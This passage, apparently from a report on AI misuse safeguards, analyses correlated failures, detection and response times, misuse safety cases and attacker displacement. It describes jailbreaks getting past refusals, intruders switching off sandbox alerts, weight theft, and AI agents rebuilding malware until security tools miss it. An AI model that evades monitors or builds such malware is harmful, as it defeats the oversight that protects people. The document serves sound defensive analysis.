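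- Similar AI models may make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that an AI judge favours models that resemble it. A company that uses related models to answer requests, filter them and investigate alerts could have the same blind spot three times.
- Refusals and classifiers may follow the same written policy. If the policy overlooks a kind of harm, both will let it through.
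- A stolen identity can get a thief past access controls and also make the thief's requests look like a trusted customer's.
- An intruder or agent with administrator access may be able to open a sandbox and switch off the alerts about it.
- A company may be unwilling to pay for safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, include this among the failures that different safety techniques could share. The same commercial pressure could shorten testing, reduce the number of investigators and delay security work.

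Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case out of ten billion, but if they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in one case out of ten. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different cases to a more reliable one that duplicates existing protection. This favours OSINT by outside groups, which catch relatively little but don't depend on the developer's models, staff or budget.

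### Layers on one route do not protect another

Multiplying miss rates makes sense only if an attack has to pass every layer. Suppose 200 attempts at misuse go through a developer's API in a year. Safety training stops 90% of them, and monitoring stops 80% of the remaining 20, so 4 succeed. Another 20 attempts use a private copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Neither defence applies to these attempts, so all 20 get the model's help.

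| Change | Successes through the API | Attempts with a private copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Halve monitoring's misses | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Make monitoring perfect | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Halve the use of private copies | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Halving the number of attempts that monitoring misses would prevent 2 successes, and perfect monitoring would prevent 4. Halving the use of copies would prevent 10 attempts. If the 10 people who could no longer get a copy used the API instead, training and monitoring would stop all but 0.2 of them on average.

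The figures are again illustrative, and the best investment depends on them. If only 2 attempts were made through private copies, halving the copies would prevent 1 attempt, while better monitoring would still prevent 2 successes. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much misuse happens through each route, and private copies are the hardest to count. If the developer has published the weights, security can't reduce the number of copies.

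### The time to detect and respond

Ziosi and colleagues classify monitoring as mainly a means of detection and escalation, which reduces risk only if it leads to a timely response. Real-time filters are an exception because they block harmful content themselves.

The way a company counts alerts can hide its dependence on people to act on them. One AI judge in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. The judge missed 1.4% of the actions if every referral counts as a success, but 9.8% if nobody is there to act on the referrals.

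When harm accumulates at a steady rate, a simple model is:

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to respond)

The dating-app studio, for example, sent roughly 170,000 AI-written messages a day, so stopping it ten days earlier would have prevented about 1.7 million. The number of messages is only a rough measure of harm.

The model no longer works once an attack has finished. Suppose a thief copies 1,000 customer records an hour and has them all after three hours. A company that stops the thief after one hour loses 1,000 records, but one that takes a day or a week loses all 3,000. Reducing the response time from a week to a day therefore saves none of these records, although it may prevent further attacks.

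Some real attacks are about this fast. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an intruder started with a single stolen developer token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigation that begins the next morning can't prevent such a takeover. Filters that act immediately might, as might security controls that limit what one token can access. Slower investigations are more useful against longer campaigns, such as those that use a stolen AI key for weeks.

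A finding can also go out of date before it reaches other defenders. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products could detect the operation's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A warning about one version of the malware might be useful only briefly, while information about the group's methods would probably stay useful for longer.

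More layers of defence do not necessarily shorten the delay. If every layer sends its alerts to the same team, one wrong decision by that team can make them all useless, as happened in June when OpenAI's staff let the cyber evaluation continue.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer, who has to show that its AI assistant does not increase expected large-scale harm by more than a chosen amount. The case estimates risk from the strength of the safeguards and the time the developer needs to respond.

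Experts first write a set of requests that someone planning the harm would need answered. Testers then try to get those answers despite the refusals and filters, and the developer records how long this takes them. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose when the company bans their accounts. The result is the extra time an attacker needs because of the safeguards.

The developer uses that result to estimate the expected harm per year:

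expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards change *p(t)* because an attacker has to work longer for the same chance of success. The developer does the calculation with and without the assistant. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the harm the assistant adds.

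In a simplified example with invented figures, 100 people a year attempt the harm, and each person who completes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days of work needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 10 | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 50 | 5 |

The assistant adds 4.5 successes a year without safeguards and 0.5 with them. The number falls because most people give up before getting past the safeguards, though a patient attacker still can.

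Safeguards can also weaken after release, so the testers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If they find that the risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so a one-month response was fast enough.

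Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulated among attackers for two and a half months before the developer noticed, the correction might come after three and a half months, which would be too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, but a widely shared one probably would, and the risk would then rise faster.

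The whole safety case depends on the safeguards staying in place. The evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and a brief judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. RAND's work on state attackers makes that judgement hard to accept for a valuable model. Someone who stole the weights would face none of the delays that the testers measured, but the calculated risk would still be low because the calculation covers only use through the API. A developer would need a second safety case for its information security before it could rely on this one.

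The calculation also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic's biological cases involved trained scientists, some at established institutions. Experts may need fewer answers from the model and may be willing to work for years.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits, describing the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also say this kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, which is a particular problem for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that safety cases work best for mature technology with well-understood risks, and that for AI they may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out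 dangers nobody has identified.

The method is still better than a list of safeguards, because a critic can change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. It seems better suited to slow projects by amateurs than to fast cyberattacks or state programmes.

### When attackers move elsewhere

Clymer and colleagues' method measures the harm that one company's assistant adds. If an attacker switches to a competitor's model, that therefore counts as a success for the company, even if the victim suffers just as much.

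The benefit to the public depends on how many attackers move and how much help they get afterwards:

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × e

Here *d* is the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model, and *e* is how much harm they can do with it compared with the original. Suppose 70% of them switch. If the new model lets them do 40% as much harm, the block prevents 72% of the harm. If the new model lets them do just as much harm, the block prevents only 30%.

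Zhipu's reported move to less protected models and the bird flu researcher's use of weaker Claude models show that blocks can push people to other models. Anthropic believed that both got less useful results from its models. If so, the blocks partly worked. But two cases are too few to show how often attackers switch, and no AI company appears to have published a rate.

A partial success may also be temporary. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by several months, so *e* should rise as they catch up. The delay is valuable if others use it, for example to fix software flaws or improve the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, but otherwise the same harm may happen later.

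Displacement can also make later misuse harder to detect. Someone who moves to an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no records with a company. If they move to another hosted model instead, its provider has records, and a warning from the first company may help it find the new account. A ban that pushes someone onto private hardware prevents some immediate harm but also ends the developer's chance to learn what that person does next. This doesn't justify leaving a dangerous account open, but it means that counting bans exaggerates what monitoring has achieved.

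Companies could estimate displacement by checking how often people whose accounts one company has banned reappear on another's service. The result would be a minimum, because it would exclude anyone who had moved to private hardware or hidden their link to the banned account.

### Do outside defences excuse weak training?

A developer with good filters might decide to spend less on safety training. Established safety engineering gives a reason to worry about this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, engineers are supposed to make the product itself safe first, then add guards, and rely on instructions to users last, because guards can fail or people can bypass them, while safety built into the product is more likely to keep working.

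The ranking does not fully apply to AI, because refusals are part of the model but people can bypass or remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to making the product itself safe. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the data this way can reliably keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge but works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

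Weak training also leaves more attempts for the other defences to stop. In the API example, if training stopped 80% of the 200 attempts instead of 90%, 40 would reach monitoring instead of 20. With the same miss rate, 8 would succeed instead of 4. Monitoring would have to halve its miss rate to make up for the weaker training. Training also matters where a company has switched its filters off, as OpenAI had when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

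In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks without filters than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which suggests that at least one company has not let its filters replace training. Developers sometimes relax a model's restrictions when they have other protection. Anthropic does this for approved users of Mythos 5.2, which is reasonable if its checks on those users work.

The objection is therefore a good reason to test safety training with the filters off, so that strong monitoring cannot hide a weak model. Developers also need to test the defences together, because testing them separately does not show how often they fail on the same attack.
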